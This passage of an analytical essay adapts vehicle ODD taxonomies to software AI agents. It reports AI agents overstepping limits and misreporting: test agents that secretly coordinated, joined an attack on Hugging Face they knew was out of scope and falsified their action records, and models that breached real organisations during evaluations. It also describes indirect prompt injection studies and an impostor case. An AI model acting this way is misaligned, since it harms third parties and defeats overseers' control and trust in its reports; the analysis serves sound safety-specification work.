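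These results provide little evidence about slow services. The team even kept outages and rate limits at the model providers from distorting the scores by pausing the clock during each response and then advancing it by a matching amount. The Time scenarios show that an agent has less time to wait for services when its model is slow.

The latency limit in an operational design domain (ODD) depends on the task's deadline and the agent's own computation time. Suppose a task has a deadline of D seconds and n steps, each with m seconds of computation and s seconds of waiting for a service. The agent finishes on time only if n(m + s) ≤ D, so s can be at most D/n − m. With a deadline of three minutes, six steps and 12 seconds of computation per step, a service may take up to 18 seconds per call. With 35 seconds of computation per step, the agent would miss the deadline even if the service responded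 instantly.

A car's limits are also linked, with a lower top speed in rain, for example, so the vehicle standards can express a latency limit that depends on the model. However, a car copes with rain by slowing down, whereas an agent that takes longer to think when a service is slow is more likely to miss its deadline.

### When a service is out of reach

An outage removes a service from the agent's environment, whereas fog only makes a road harder to see. For vehicles, Khastgir suggests signal strength as an attribute of connectivity, which treats a connection as a matter of degree. That works for an agent whose connection is merely slow. If a site is unreachable, as some were in the *WebFovea* study, the agent has fewer resources, and the ODD should treat the site as missing.

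Khastgir requires connectivity attributes only when a vehicle needs a connection to drive safely. An agent that works through websites needs a connection for almost everything, including its fallback. A car with working sensors and brakes can usually still stop after losing a signal, but an agent cannot undo a half-finished edit on a server it cannot reach. If its own network has failed, it also cannot ask a person for help.

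A missing reply also leaves the agent unsure whether its action took effect. If it sends a booking request and receives no reply, trying again could reserve two seats, and giving up could leave the traveller with none. A latency threshold doesn't solve this, because the agent still has to find out whether the booking was made. An ODD could require it to check the list of bookings when the connection returns, and exclude services that offer no such list.

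### Does ISO's wider definition solve the problem?

ISO's 2023 definition includes conditions of the environment that are not scenery. A defender of the vehicle categories could therefore reply that slow services, rate limits and lost connections all qualify, whatever their causes. This reading is practical because someone who discovers a new kind of failure can record it without first arguing about where it belongs.

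Under the 2020 wording, an engineer can expect to need an instrument, a unit and a threshold to check a condition in this category. The 2023 wording puts rainfall under the same heading as whether a booking exists, so she can no longer tell from the category how to check a condition. A team could file "rate limited" there, set a threshold for refusals, and never notice that the remedy was to slow its own agent down.

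The remainder clause also leaves the boundary of the environment unclear. If an outside company runs the language model, load on that company's servers is an environmental condition, while the reasoning setting is the developer's choice. Both change how long the agent takes to respond, so measuring response time alone would not separate their effects.

A narrower definition of environmental conditions would suit software agents better. It could cover only measurable states that affect several resources at once and continue when the agent stops, such as a network failure or a cloud outage. The latency of one booking site would then go in the entry for that site, as ice goes with the road surface. That entry could still give the unit, interval and bands for latency, but the agent would have to measure the latency during the task.

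## Users, other agents and attackers as dynamic elements

A software agent usually shares its environment with others. While it works, the user's colleagues may change the records it is editing, customers may send it messages, other agents may compete for the same seats, and an attacker may try to misuse it. Other road users are dynamic elements in a vehicle's ODD, so the traffic attributes are the obvious starting point for describing these parties.

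### Traffic attributes and their counterparts

Khastgir divides dynamic elements into traffic and the subject vehicle, and ISO kept this division in 2023. The table below lists his attributes for traffic. In "agent type", "agent" means any road user, and the types must include animals and vulnerable road users, who are more easily injured than people inside a car or lorry. Khastgir does not define density, volume or flow rate. In traffic engineering, density is normally the number of vehicles on a length of road, volume is the number that pass a point in a given period, and flow rate is a count over a short period converted to an hourly figure.

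As with scenery, the pairings are inferences.

| Traffic attribute | Software counterpart | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Density | Number of parties that can change the same resource | Count the accounts with permission to write |
| Volume | Changes that other parties make in a day | Read the change log |
| Flow rate | Changes per minute while the agent works | Follow the change log during the task |
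| Agent type | What a party is, and its role in the task | Account records, where they exist |
| Special vehicles | Parties with extra privileges, such as administrators | Permission settings |
| Vulnerable road users | Third parties whom the agent could harm | Ask whom each permitted action affects |
| Animals | Programs that ignore the usual rules, such as a faulty script | Hardly possible in advance |

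Flow rate is the most useful of the three quantities because it helps to estimate the risk that two parties will overwrite each other's work. Suppose other people change a customer record r times a minute on average, and the agent waits t minutes between reading the record and saving it. If the changes arrive independently, the chance of at least one during the wait is 1 − e^(−rt). With one change an hour and a ten-minute wait, the chance is about 15%. If the agent rereads the record one second before saving, it falls to about 0.03%. Real changes tend to cluster, since a customer who has just moved house may phone a staff member and message the agent on the same morning, so the true risk is probably higher than the formula gives while the agent is working on that record.

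Density, here the number of users with permission to edit a record, is a weaker guide to this risk. Five hundred employees may have permission to edit a record that changes only once a month. However, a specifier can count permissions before the task starts, which isn't possible with the cars on a road before a trip.

To specify agent type, the specifier needs to know both what a party is and what it is doing in the task. The ISO standard *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems — Scenario categorization* tags road users by type and by their role relative to the subject vehicle. Roles matter in software too, because the same person may be a customer in one task and a supplier in another, and the agent should share different information with her in each.

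Special vehicles are a looser match for administrators. An ambulance has priority for a few minutes and signals it with a siren, whereas an administrator who can delete accounts or cut off the agent's access always has that privilege, and her messages don't show it.

The counterpart of a vulnerable road user is a third party whom the agent could harm. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a paper on tracing agents to their owners, sorts the targets of malicious agents into systems, individuals, collectives, commons and AI systems. Its examples include a scam that runs hundreds of romantic conversations at once and an agent that copies a website's content for resale. The list is a reasonable start for an ODD, because a well-meaning agent can harm the same targets by accident, for instance by overloading a small website with requests. But the categories come from research on deliberate attacks, so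 "individuals" does not separate the user's customers from strangers named in a document.

### Parked vehicles, dormant accounts and scheduled jobs

Parked cars count as traffic because they could pull out at any time. Steimle, Menzel and Maurer (2021), in *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches*, prefer the term "movable objects" to "dynamic elements" for this reason. *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic* (2020) puts parked cars and people standing still in the same layer as moving traffic.

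*A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026) uses the three categories but classifies parked cars differently, listing those by the pavement as scenery. In its example, a pedestrian pulled along by a dog steps out from between the parked cars, which matter only because they block the view, as a hedge would.

Steimle and colleagues would allow objects to be classified by whether they move in a single test scenario. In their example, an aluminium can is scenery if it stays where it is and a movable object if it is supposed to roll. But whoever writes a test scenario decides in advance what will move. An ODD has to allow for every trip, and its writer cannot know which parked car will pull out, so the capacity to move is a safer basis for classification than motion.

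Nothing in a database moves, so the nearest software equivalent of movement is the capacity to act. Someone who left a company a year ago may still have a working login. A scheduled job, a program that runs at a set time, may do nothing all day and then rewrite every price at midnight. Both are easy to miss if the specifier checks only the past few hours of activity, but they appear in the list of permissions and the timetable of jobs. For an agent that works overnight, the ODD could exclude the minutes around midnight or require the agent to read the prices again afterwards.

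The comparison works less well for things that people move. The *6-Layer Model* counts refuse bins as dynamic objects because residents push them to the street for collection. But a document that people move between folders is still a resource, and the people moving it are the acting parties.

### Other parties can redirect the agent

Road users affect a vehicle mainly through their position and speed. Some also give signals, such as a driver waving another car on or a police officer stopping traffic, but these have only a few meanings, and none gives the vehicle a new destination. Users, other agents and attackers affect a software agent mainly through language, so they can ask for anything the agent is able to do. For example, a booking agent may receive a question about train times or a request to cancel someone else's ticket.

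Some vehicles also exchange messages. The *6-Layer Model* gives digital information its own layer and stresses that describing a message is particularly important when its content differs from the facts. A false report of a closed road could send a car on a long detour to the same destination, whereas a software agent that trusts the wrong message may start a different task.

An agent's ODD needs to cover both what other parties can do to the resources and what they can get the agent to do. A vehicle's ODD can describe other road users without describing what they might persuade the vehicle to do. Whose instructions the agent should follow depends on its configuration and authority, but the specifier must always find out who can send it text.

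### Pages that are scenery and actor at once

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker redirects an agent without sending it a message, by placing text in a resource that the agent reads and wrongly treats as an instruction. The page containing the text is scenery, because it stays at an address where the agent finds it. It also lets the attacker act on the agent, possibly months after last visiting the site.

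The vehicle definition covers only the time frame of the driving task, so it excludes someone who planted text in a review last month. The closest road equivalent is an oil spill, which Khastgir classes as surface contamination, under scenery. An ODD does not need to record who spilled the oil, because the oil affects every car in much the same way whatever that person intended. But the effect of planted text depends on what its author wants the agent to do.

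Checks designed for scenery can also give false reassurance. A developer can prevent unexpected changes by saving a copy of a page, but the copy will include any text an attacker has already planted. The specifier therefore has to ask who could have changed a resource before the task as well as who can change it during the task.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, measured how often these attacks succeed. In a public competition with prizes, 464 people attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios, in which agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. Each attacker controlled one fixed part of what the agent read, such as an email, a file or part of a web page. In 32 of the scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final reply met certain criteria, which always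 included giving the user no sign of what had happened. One such action was marking an email about a contract deadline as read, so that the user would miss the deadline. About 3% of attempts succeeded (8,648 of about 272,000), with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Dziemian and colleagues treat these results as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn, not as an estimate of how often attacks happen. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for, advantages that real attackers usually lack. The models also date from 2025, and most ran with extended reasoning turned off. However, a rate per attempt can make an agent look safer than it is, because an attacker can keep trying. At a 0.5% success rate, 200 attempts produce one success on average. The comparison between models is approximate because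 participants chose which of the anonymised models to attack and a few skilled people strongly influenced the results.

Unlike weather, attackers also adapt. Rain does not get heavier because a car handles it badly, so a test at 10 millimetres an hour stays informative. An attacker will look for whatever the agent handles worst, and an agent that passed last year's attacks may fail against new ones.

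Excluding attackers from an ODD, as one excludes motorways, would not keep them away. The specifier can instead exclude places where strangers can write. A shopping agent could read product descriptions, which only the shop can edit, and skip customer reviews. If the user needs the reviews, the agent could read them while it has no means of payment. Neither measure helps if the shop itself is dishonest.

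The *6-Layer Model* puts a traffic light with the road network but its changing colours with digital information, so one object can have properties in two layers. For a page that is both scenery and a means of acting, this suggests treating the address and format as scenery and everyone who can write on it as an acting party. This works only if the specifier looks at each part of the page separately, because one page may contain text from its owner, an advertiser and hundreds of reviewers.

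### Human, agent or attacker

A vehicle can usually use its cameras to distinguish a cyclist from a lorry by size and shape, but a software agent receives text, and a person, another agent and an attacker can all produce the same words. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that some systems depend on the assumption that a human is on the other side, and they examine the erosion of that assumption as one of several problems.

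An agent's identity is harder to verify than a person's. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that people prove who they are with something they are, have or know, such as a fingerprint, a phone or a password, and that these proofs are ultimately tied to one body that is hard to copy. An agent has no body, and its behaviour cannot serve as a fingerprint because the same prompt may lead to different actions each time.

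An agent may also check identity well in one channel and badly in another. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a test in which someone posed as a live agent's owner. The agent detected the impostor in one channel but accepted the same person in another, where it complied with requests to delete files and hand over administrative access. This is a single case, but it is a good reason for an ODD to list both the parties that may reach the agent and the channels each may use.

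Density is also less meaningful when identity is uncertain. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) considers an adversary who runs many agents, each with its own valid identity. Traffic density can be measured by counting cars, but a hundred accounts may belong to one person. A limit on the number of parties is therefore useful only if the specifier can count the owners.

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) calls for agent identifiers that another organisation can verify without prior contact, a way to check which model and prompt an agent is running, and a record linking every action to an identity. These measures would make it easier to find out who is responsible for an agent's actions. They would not show whether a message is safe to act on, since a properly identified agent can pass on text that an attacker planted elsewhere.

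Meanwhile, "unknown" has to be one of the agent types in an ODD, with limits of its own. A booking agent might give train times to an unknown party but refuse to tell it who has booked a seat. Reid and colleagues offer another way to classify counterparts, by the rules they share:

- One organisation governs every agent in the system.
- Several organisations put their agents into a shared environment and agree on rules for it.
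- Agents meet through public infrastructure, where no central authority governs them.

A specifier can often tell which of these applies even when she cannot identify any counterpart, so this is easier to check than agent type. It also indicates what she can do about a badly behaved agent. If her own organisation runs the agent, she can have it switched off, but on the open internet she can usually only block it.

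### When other agents were supposed to be absent

A specifier may decide that the simplest condition is to have no other parties. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a test of hacking skill with tens of thousands of agents that it intended to keep isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the test for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 of the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The numbers are approximate because the investigators had an incomplete record and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts.

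The agents communicated through a shared repository from which they installed software packages. A specifier would naturally list a package repository as a resource, and might never think of it as a way for agents to communicate. To check a claim that agents are isolated, the specifier would need to list everything that two copies of the agent can both write to, including services used only for routine work.

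The messages also changed what agents did. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work, directly or through others, from one coordinating agent. None of this work was part of the tasks OpenAI had given them.

A separate system that the agents cannot alter should monitor conditions such as isolation. Khastgir requires an automated driving system to monitor the ODD attributes itself while it drives, which makes sense because a car has no reason to misreport them. But OpenAI's agents took part in the attack even though they recognised that it was out of scope, and the investigators found small-scale falsification of the record of an agent's actions in about 7% of the transcripts. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know that its agents were hacking Hugging Face.

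### Is influence a better criterion than movement?

For software agents, a dynamic element could be defined as anything that can influence the agent's decisions. This would include a reviewer who wrote last month and will never return, a dormant login, and other copies of the agent. "Movable" has no literal meaning for software, and "able to act during the task" would exclude the reviewer.

Influence on a vehicle's decisions is far too broad a criterion to define a category, however, because speed limits and rain also influence those decisions. Khastgir's attributes are in the taxonomy because they affect whether the vehicle can drive safely, so this criterion would put nearly all of them under dynamic elements. For a software agent, it would include every page the agent reads and every service that is slow to reply. Like ISO's wider definition of environmental conditions, the category would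 then give no guidance on how to check what is in it.

The criterion is more useful if it applies only to parties. Steimle and colleagues adopt an earlier definition of an actor as "an element of a scene acting on its own behalf", with individual goals and values. Goals distinguish a customer from an attacker who sends the same message, but an engineer cannot observe them. The *6-Layer Model* leaves out goals and values because it describes only what is physically observable.

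An organisation can observe who has permission to write, at least on its own systems. A workable version of the criterion would therefore count a party as a dynamic element if it can change what the agent reads or works on, or could have done so before the task began. This includes the reviewer, the dormant login and the owner of the midnight job, but excludes rain and its counterpart, a cloud outage.

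This version is hard to apply because almost every web page has an author. An agent that browses freely would have millions of acting parties, too many for any ODD to list. The specifier would need to group them, for example into the user's colleagues, the owners of named sites and everyone else, and set the tightest limits on what the agent may do after reading text from the last group.

Even then, the criterion omits people whom the agent can affect but who cannot affect it. Suppose an agent is about to email a supplier a spreadsheet that includes the home addresses of former employees. These people have no accounts on the system, send the agent no messages and do not know that it exists. Khastgir makes vulnerable road users part of traffic, so an ODD covers people the vehicle might injure. An agent's ODD needs a separate entry for third parties. To fill it in, the specifier would have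 to work out whom each permitted action could affect and how, since the people at risk may never appear in a log or a list of permissions.

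## The agent's configuration, task and authority

Whether an agent works safely also depends on how its developer configured it, what task it has, and who may give it instructions. These conditions do not fit well into any of the three vehicle categories. The vehicle standards have had to address part of this problem, though, because a car also has a top speed, a driver and parts that can fail.

### The vehicle inside its own operating domain

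Khastgir counts the subject vehicle as a dynamic element. Besides the vehicle's speed, an ODD may include fixed routes and "behaviour capability", such as whether the vehicle can change lanes or turn right. He suggests using these capabilities to describe a reduced mode, in which the vehicle does less because of bad weather, traffic or a fault in the vehicle itself. ASAM's *OpenODD Concept Paper* also includes the vehicle, but mainly for its designed speed.

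The definition allows this because the vehicle moves, but the category then gives an engineer poor guidance on how to check its contents. Other road users have to be observed live, while a top speed is a setting that the developer chooses and software enforces.

Delegates to a United Nations working group disagreed about whether such settings belong in an ODD. Law Insider's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) definition* reproduces a drafting note in which China asked for a footnote limiting the ODD to conditions outside the vehicle. The United Kingdom objected that the maximum speed was already an ODD parameter. The Netherlands agreed, citing a lane-keeping system whose ODD limits it to a single lane. SAE, the engineering society behind the industry's levels of automation, sided with China, arguing that a car's own limit of 60 kilometres an hour is an internal constraint, while working on roads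 with speeds of up to 120 is an ODD condition. The chair added the footnote in square brackets, and the note gives no final decision.

SAE's distinction also applies to software agents. "The agent changes at most 20 records in one task" describes the agent, whereas "other people change up to 500 records an hour" describes its surroundings. Both numbers affect the risk that two parties overwrite each other's work, but the developer can guarantee only the first.

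### Operational design conditions

According to WP.29's *Common Functional Performance Requirements for Automated Driving Systems and ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2020), a page that records discussions in the UN forum for vehicle regulations, China had earlier proposed a wider concept, "operational design conditions", out of concern that the ODD did not take account of the driver's state. The concern makes most sense at Level 3, where the car may hand back control. A clear, dry motorway is inside such a car's ODD even if the driver is asleep, but the system is safe to use only if she is awake.

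In the Chinese standards, operational design conditions combine the ODD, which there means only the surroundings, with the state of the vehicle and of the people in it. The national standard *Intelligent and connected vehicles* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2025) gives the detailed list. OpenODC's *Open Platform for Automated Driving Operational Design Conditions*, an independent project that turned the standard into machine-readable files, lists 144 elements in seven categories. Five categories describe the surroundings, one the driver and passengers, and one the vehicle.

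ISO is more cautious and covers "vehicle internal aspects" in an informative annex, which is not binding. It refers readers there for factors that constrain the system apart from the ODD. The main text still includes the subject vehicle under dynamic elements, so ISO treats some aspects of the vehicle as part of the ODD and others as separate from it.

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Design of Operational Design Condition for Automated Driving System*, argue that the wider concept of the operational design condition could replace the ODD, because a vehicle's internal state is also key to judging whether it can operate safely. The concept may soon carry legal weight in China. The voluntary standard *Intelligent and connected vehicle* (2024) requires the driving system to respond when its operational design conditions are about to fail. Binding standards based on it will take effect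 in July 2027, Yicai reported in *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving* (August 2026).

Two rules in the 2025 standard would suit software agents. A developer must mark each condition as allowed or not allowed, and the system must be able to identify these conditions continuously. A condition that is not allowed prevents the system from starting or makes it stop. An agent should not start with the wrong model version, and it should end its task when it reaches a spending limit.

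### Settings that belong in the specification

The table extends the idea of vehicle state to an agent that books travel. The pairings are inferences, and the limits are only examples.

| Agent setting | Nearest vehicle counterpart | Example limit | When to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Release of the driving software | One named version at one reasoning setting | Before the task |
| Tools | Behaviour capabilities, such as turning right | Search and hold seats, but not pay | Before the task |
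| Memory | None close | Notes about this customer, none older than 30 days | Before the task and at each new note |
| Spending limit | Top speed | £300 a task | Before each payment |
| Step limit | Driving range | 50 actions a task | Before each action |

The model version affects every other limit. The experiment by Liu and colleagues showed that the same server updates can harm one model far more than another, so knowing how much change one model tolerates tells a developer little about how much the next will tolerate.

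For this reason, the model version should identify the system that the ODD describes, rather than be one of the ODD's conditions. *First principles for the definition of the ODD* (2022), a paper from DGITM, the French government's transport directorate, treats a vehicle with a fault as a different system with its own ODD, and does the same for a vehicle that gets help from roadside equipment or a control station. If the travel agent switched to a smaller model whenever the usual one was overloaded, it would have two ODDs under this approach, and the one for the smaller model might allow only searches. An agent whose payments a person approves would have another, probably wider, ODD.

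ASAM insists that each driving feature has only one ODD, which is compatible with this position even though the two seem to conflict. In ASAM's example, a motorway feature that works by day and by night has one ODD covering both. Day and night are conditions for the same feature, whereas a new model replaces the thing the conditions apply to.

Tools fall under two categories. The booking site's interface, including its release and latency, is scenery, while the agent's ability to call it is configuration. The distinction matters when the developer removes a tool, because the site has not changed but the agent can no longer cancel a booking there, even to correct its own mistake.

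Memory is harder to classify. An agent's stored notes could count as scenery, because they are files, or as part of the agent, because they can change its behaviour while everything around it stays the same. The second classification is better for testing, since a developer who tests an agent with an empty memory learns little about how it will behave after six months of notes, some of which may repeat text that an attacker planted. A workable compromise is to treat each note as a resource with a date and a source, and to record under configuration whether memory is on and how long notes last.

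A step limit can cause harm if it stops the agent partway through a booking. Suppose moving one booking takes three actions: cancelling the old ticket, buying the new one and telling the traveller. With a limit of 50 actions, the agent moves 16 bookings in 48 actions, uses the last two to replace the seventeenth ticket, and stops before telling the traveller. The developer can prevent this by letting the agent start a booking only if at least three actions remain.

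Many other settings affect what an agent does, including the wording of its standing instructions and the order in which it sees its tools. An ODD that listed them all would be unreadable. Sun and colleagues want operational design conditions to be relevant to safety, perceivable and as few as possible. A specifier who follows these criteria could give the whole configuration a version number and list only the settings that need their own limits.

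An agent has no passengers, but a person who approves its actions is in a similar position to a driver at Level 3. Her availability and her workload are both conditions. If she receives 200 requests an hour, she has 18 seconds for each. The discussions WP.29 records also covered drivers who put weights on the steering wheel to imitate a hand. A script that clicks "approve" on every request would defeat the supervision of an agent in the same way. An ODD can limit the number of requests an hour, but software cannot easily establish that anyone read them, so this condition fits poorly with the Chinese rule on continuous identification.

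### The same folder, two tasks

A vehicle's ODD does not need to specify the task, because the task is always driving. The passenger may be going to a hospital or a beach, but choosing the destination is not part of the dynamic driving task, and the car has to take the next bend in the same way.

An agent's user chooses its goal and much of how it pursues that goal. A one-sentence instruction may determine which resources the agent uses, whom it affects, and whether anyone can undo the result.

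Suppose a charity keeps 300 documents in a shared folder without a backup. Ten employees can edit the files, and an outside accountant can add new ones. On Monday an employee asks the agent for a one-page summary of the folder. On Tuesday she asks it to delete the files that nobody needs.

| Condition | Summarising | Deleting |
|---|---|---|
| Some files exist in only one copy | Acceptable, because reading leaves them intact | Unacceptable without a backup |
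| Searches sometimes return partial results | Acceptable if the summary lists the files it covers | Unacceptable, because a file looks unused if the search misses the document that refers to it |
| Colleagues edit files during the task | Acceptable, though the summary may be slightly out of date | Unacceptable, because someone may need a file the agent is about to delete |
| An outsider can add files | Acceptable if a person reviews the summary, which planted text could distort | Unacceptable, because planted text could influence which files disappear |

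The folder, the service and the people were the same on Monday and Tuesday, so a survey of the files, a measurement of search quality and a list of permissions would have given the same results on both days. None of them would have shown that the agent should refuse the second request.

The tolerable error rate also differs. If the agent misjudges one document in 100, the summary will contain about three mistakes, which a reader can find by checking the files. If the agent deletes 100 files at the same error rate, and the errors are independent, it has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of deleting at least one file that somebody needs.

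Khastgir's plain-sentence format can rule out motorways in rain. It can also express this limit without any change, using the task as the condition instead of the rain, for example "When deleting, we do not allow [folders that others can edit]". However, the taxonomy has no attribute for the task.

Another option is to treat each task as a separate feature, as a car may have one feature for motorways and another for parking. Each feature would then have its own ODD, which fits ASAM's rule and shows the developer what to test. This suits an agent with a few fixed jobs, such as issuing refunds or resetting passwords, but not one that accepts requests like "tidy this folder", because that agent decides halfway through whether tidying includes deleting.

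For open-ended requests, the ODD should classify tasks by their effects, such as reading, adding, changing, deleting, sending and paying. Software can usually recognise these effects when the agent calls a tool, but it cannot determine in advance what a request to "tidy" will involve. The specifier still has to check whether one effect can produce the same result as another. For example, if the agent moves a file from a shared folder to a private one, other employees lose access to it just as if it had been deleted.

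An action's effects do not capture its purpose. An agent might read a traveller's medical notes to arrange a wheelchair at the airport, or to choose which insurance advertisement to send her. The file, the tool and the effect are the same, but most travellers would accept only the first use. One vehicle scheme also includes purpose. An appendix to the French paper describes a list of seven categories that begins with "use of transportation", presumably so that a vehicle carrying passengers can have different limits from one carrying parcels.

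### Who may instruct the agent, and for whom

Khastgir leaves two people out of the ODD definition, the human driver and the dispatcher, who sends automated vehicles on their trips. During trials the dispatcher may still monitor the operating conditions, and she may lower the vehicle's top speed in rain. Khastgir asks only that drivers and dispatchers take the ODD's limits into account, and ISO's 2022 draft also requires the ODD to be understandable to them. Khastgir does not explain the omission, but it is reasonable for a car, because who sends it has no bearing on how it should drive.

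For an agent, the same request may be safe from one person and harmful from another. Suppose the travel agent receives the message "Please cancel the Thursday ticket". If the traveller wrote it, the agent should cancel. If her assistant wrote it, whether the agent should cancel depends on what she has authorised him to do. A message from a hotel should not be enough, even if the hotel has good reason to think that the trip has been cancelled. If the sender is unknown, the agent should do nothing except perhaps tell the traveller. The ticket, the booking site and the agent's tools are the same in all four cases.

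An agent's principals are the parties whose instructions it is meant to follow, and only some of the acting parties are principals. In the July 2026 test that METR investigated, the agent that assigned work to others was an acting party that had taken the role of a principal.

Besides naming the principals, the specification has to record what each may decide and whose instruction prevails, because they may have authority over different matters and may disagree. For example, an employee may ask for a first-class seat when her employer, who is paying, allows only standard class.

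The person who gives the instructions may also not be the person the agent acts for. Suppose a carer uses the travel agent to book flights for an elderly man, paid for from his account. If the agent considers only the carer's instructions, it might spend his money on a ticket for the carer's friend. The instruction comes from a genuine principal, through the right channel and within the spending limit, so every check on the sender would pass. To catch the problem, the agent needs to know whose money it is and what it is for.

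Engineers have to look up authority in a record, such as a contract, a staff directory or a form that the traveller signed. Unlike with the conditions in the vehicle categories, they cannot survey it, measure it or see it by watching the sender. The record can change without any visible sign. For example, an assistant who moves to another department may keep the same email address. The check therefore has to happen when the instruction arrives.

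The applicable law is part of authority too. Khastgir's scenery includes areas with their own driving regulations, which is enough for a car. But an agent's work may involve several places at once. The traveller may live in Canada, her employer may be in Ireland and the hotel in Japan, while the agent runs on a server in the United States. More than one country's rules on privacy or consumer rights could apply to the same booking, so a list of regions under scenery would not settle which law the agent has to follow. The specifier can at least limit which countries the agent's customers and suppliers are in, and get legal advice on those countries.

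### Live systems and test copies

An agent may work on a live system or on a copy made for testing. Khastgir intends his taxonomy for testing, trials and deployment alike, and ISO allows an operational domain to describe synthetic test conditions. A test track for cars is usually easy to tell from a city street, but a copy of a booking site may look exactly like the live one. Pressing "buy" on the copy adds a row to a test database, while pressing it on the live site takes a traveller's money.

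Agents also differ in their authority. A company may ask an agent to break into a copy of its own system to find weaknesses, but that does not authorise the agent to break into anyone else's. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Labelling an activity a test therefore does not show that its effects will be contained.

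Under ISO's 2023 wording, whether a system is live or a copy could count as an environmental condition, but only through the remainder clause, and there is nothing to measure. The specifier should instead check that the test accounts work only on the copy and that the network blocks every address outside it. If she cannot confirm both, the ODD should treat the system as live. If the system turns out to be a copy, the agent will only have asked for approval it did not need, whereas treating a live system as a copy could harm people outside the test.

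### Should an ODD describe only the surroundings?

A defender of the vehicle categories could reply that none of this belongs in an ODD, because the model version and step limit are product requirements, the task is an input, and the list of principals concerns permissions, which many companies already manage in other software.

DGITM makes a good case, though for vehicles, for a narrow ODD that excludes the hazards a vehicle can handle and the vehicle's responses to them. If an ODD listed those hazards, the car would be highly automated for some and only partly automated for others. The driver would have to know which were which, and responsibility would become vague. DGITM also points out that descriptions based on one system's capabilities are hard to standardise, and that detection limits are probably the most sensitive trade secrets.

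Standardising would be at least as hard for agents. A hospital choosing between two agents can ask both suppliers whether their product copes with shared records, slow services and messages from strangers. But it learns little from finding that both have a step limit of 50, because one agent may do in a single step what the other does in ten. A broad ODD also gives the developer an excuse. If the agent deletes the wrong file, the developer can argue that the instruction was ambiguous and therefore outside the ODD.

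However, the system is difficult to exclude completely, even for cars. DGITM says speed is a vehicle capability and not primarily an ODD descriptor, but Khastgir makes it a required attribute. DGITM also admits that visibility and traffic density, which it keeps as descriptors, indirectly describe what the vehicle can detect and handle.

The charity's folder is a stronger objection for agents. If a limit on shared folders ignores the task, it must either be strict enough for deleting, and stop the agent from writing a harmless summary, or be loose enough for summarising, and let the agent delete the only copy of a contract. A description of the surroundings therefore has to at least refer to the task. The Chinese approach allows this because it uses the ODD only for the surroundings and records the other conditions beside it. China's position in the UN working group is therefore compatible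 with specifying everything in this section, as long as the term "ODD" does not cover all of it.

Permissions cannot replace these entries, because a permission sets what the agent may do, while a design condition records where the developer has evidence that the agent can do it safely. An administrator may let the agent delete files in any folder even though the developer has tested deletion only in private ones. Conversely, the developer may have tested payments of up to £1,000 when the company using the agent allows only £100. The agent should act only where both the permission and the design condition allow it, much as DGITM expects a vehicle to obey the traffic rules or the limits of its own domain, whichever are stricter.

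Authority involves both permissions and design conditions. The company that uses the agent decides who may instruct it, which is a permission. Whether the agent can distinguish those people from impostors is a design condition, and it may depend on the channel, as it did in *Agents of Chaos*. A developer could therefore specify the channels through which the agent may accept instructions without knowing who will be allowed to give them.

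A French decree of June 2021 defines one domain for the driving system, another for the larger technical system to which the vehicle belongs, and a third for that technical system's use on particular routes. The third must stay within the limits of the second. Responsibility for defining an agent's domain could be divided in a similar way. The developer could specify the model version, the tools and the effects it has tested. The organisation that uses the agent could then add its own accounts, principals, spending limits and countries, but these could only narrow the developer's limits. The charity could forbid its agent to delete anything, for example, but it could not allow deletion in shared folders if the developer had excluded it.

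## Other top-level categories for cars, ships and farm machines

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) published an operating-domain taxonomy with six top-level categories in September 2018, before ISO's taxonomy and two years before BSI's PAS 1883. Researchers have since proposed other divisions for cars, ships and farm machines, often because they needed a place for something that the three categories omit or include only at a lower level. Some of these additions would also help with software agents.

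### Six categories for cars

*A framework for automated driving system testable cases and scenarios* (Thorn, Kimmel and Chaka, 2018), a report for NHTSA, divides the ODD into physical infrastructure, operational constraints, objects, connectivity, environmental conditions and zones, with 22 subcategories below them. Thorn, Kimmel and Chaka wrote it to help engineers design tests. PAS 1883 did not exist yet, so they were not trying to correct the three-way split.

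*Comprehensive Multi-Environment Operational Design Domain Taxonomy for Intelligent Systems Safety Design* (Al-Shareefy, Butler and Hoang, 2024) merges several road taxonomies into one table that keeps these headings almost unchanged. Under operational constraints it lists speed limits and traffic conditions. These come from the road and other drivers, so an agent's step limit would not belong under that heading, despite its name. Under objects it lists road users and signs, though Khastgir classes signs as scenery.

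For software, the most useful difference is that zones are separate from infrastructure. A program can enforce a list of permitted web domains without knowing what is on any page, but someone has to read the pages to find out whether the agent can use them. PAS 1883 puts both under scenery, which gives an engineer less guidance on how to check them.

Layer models divide up a driving scenario, meaning one traffic situation for a test, rather than an ODD. The best-known model, from the German research project PEGASUS on testing automated vehicles, has six layers: the road, the infrastructure beside it, temporary changes to both, dynamic objects, environmental conditions and digital information. According to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026), Schuldt proposed the first version, other researchers added a fifth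 layer, and Bock and colleagues added digital information as the sixth.

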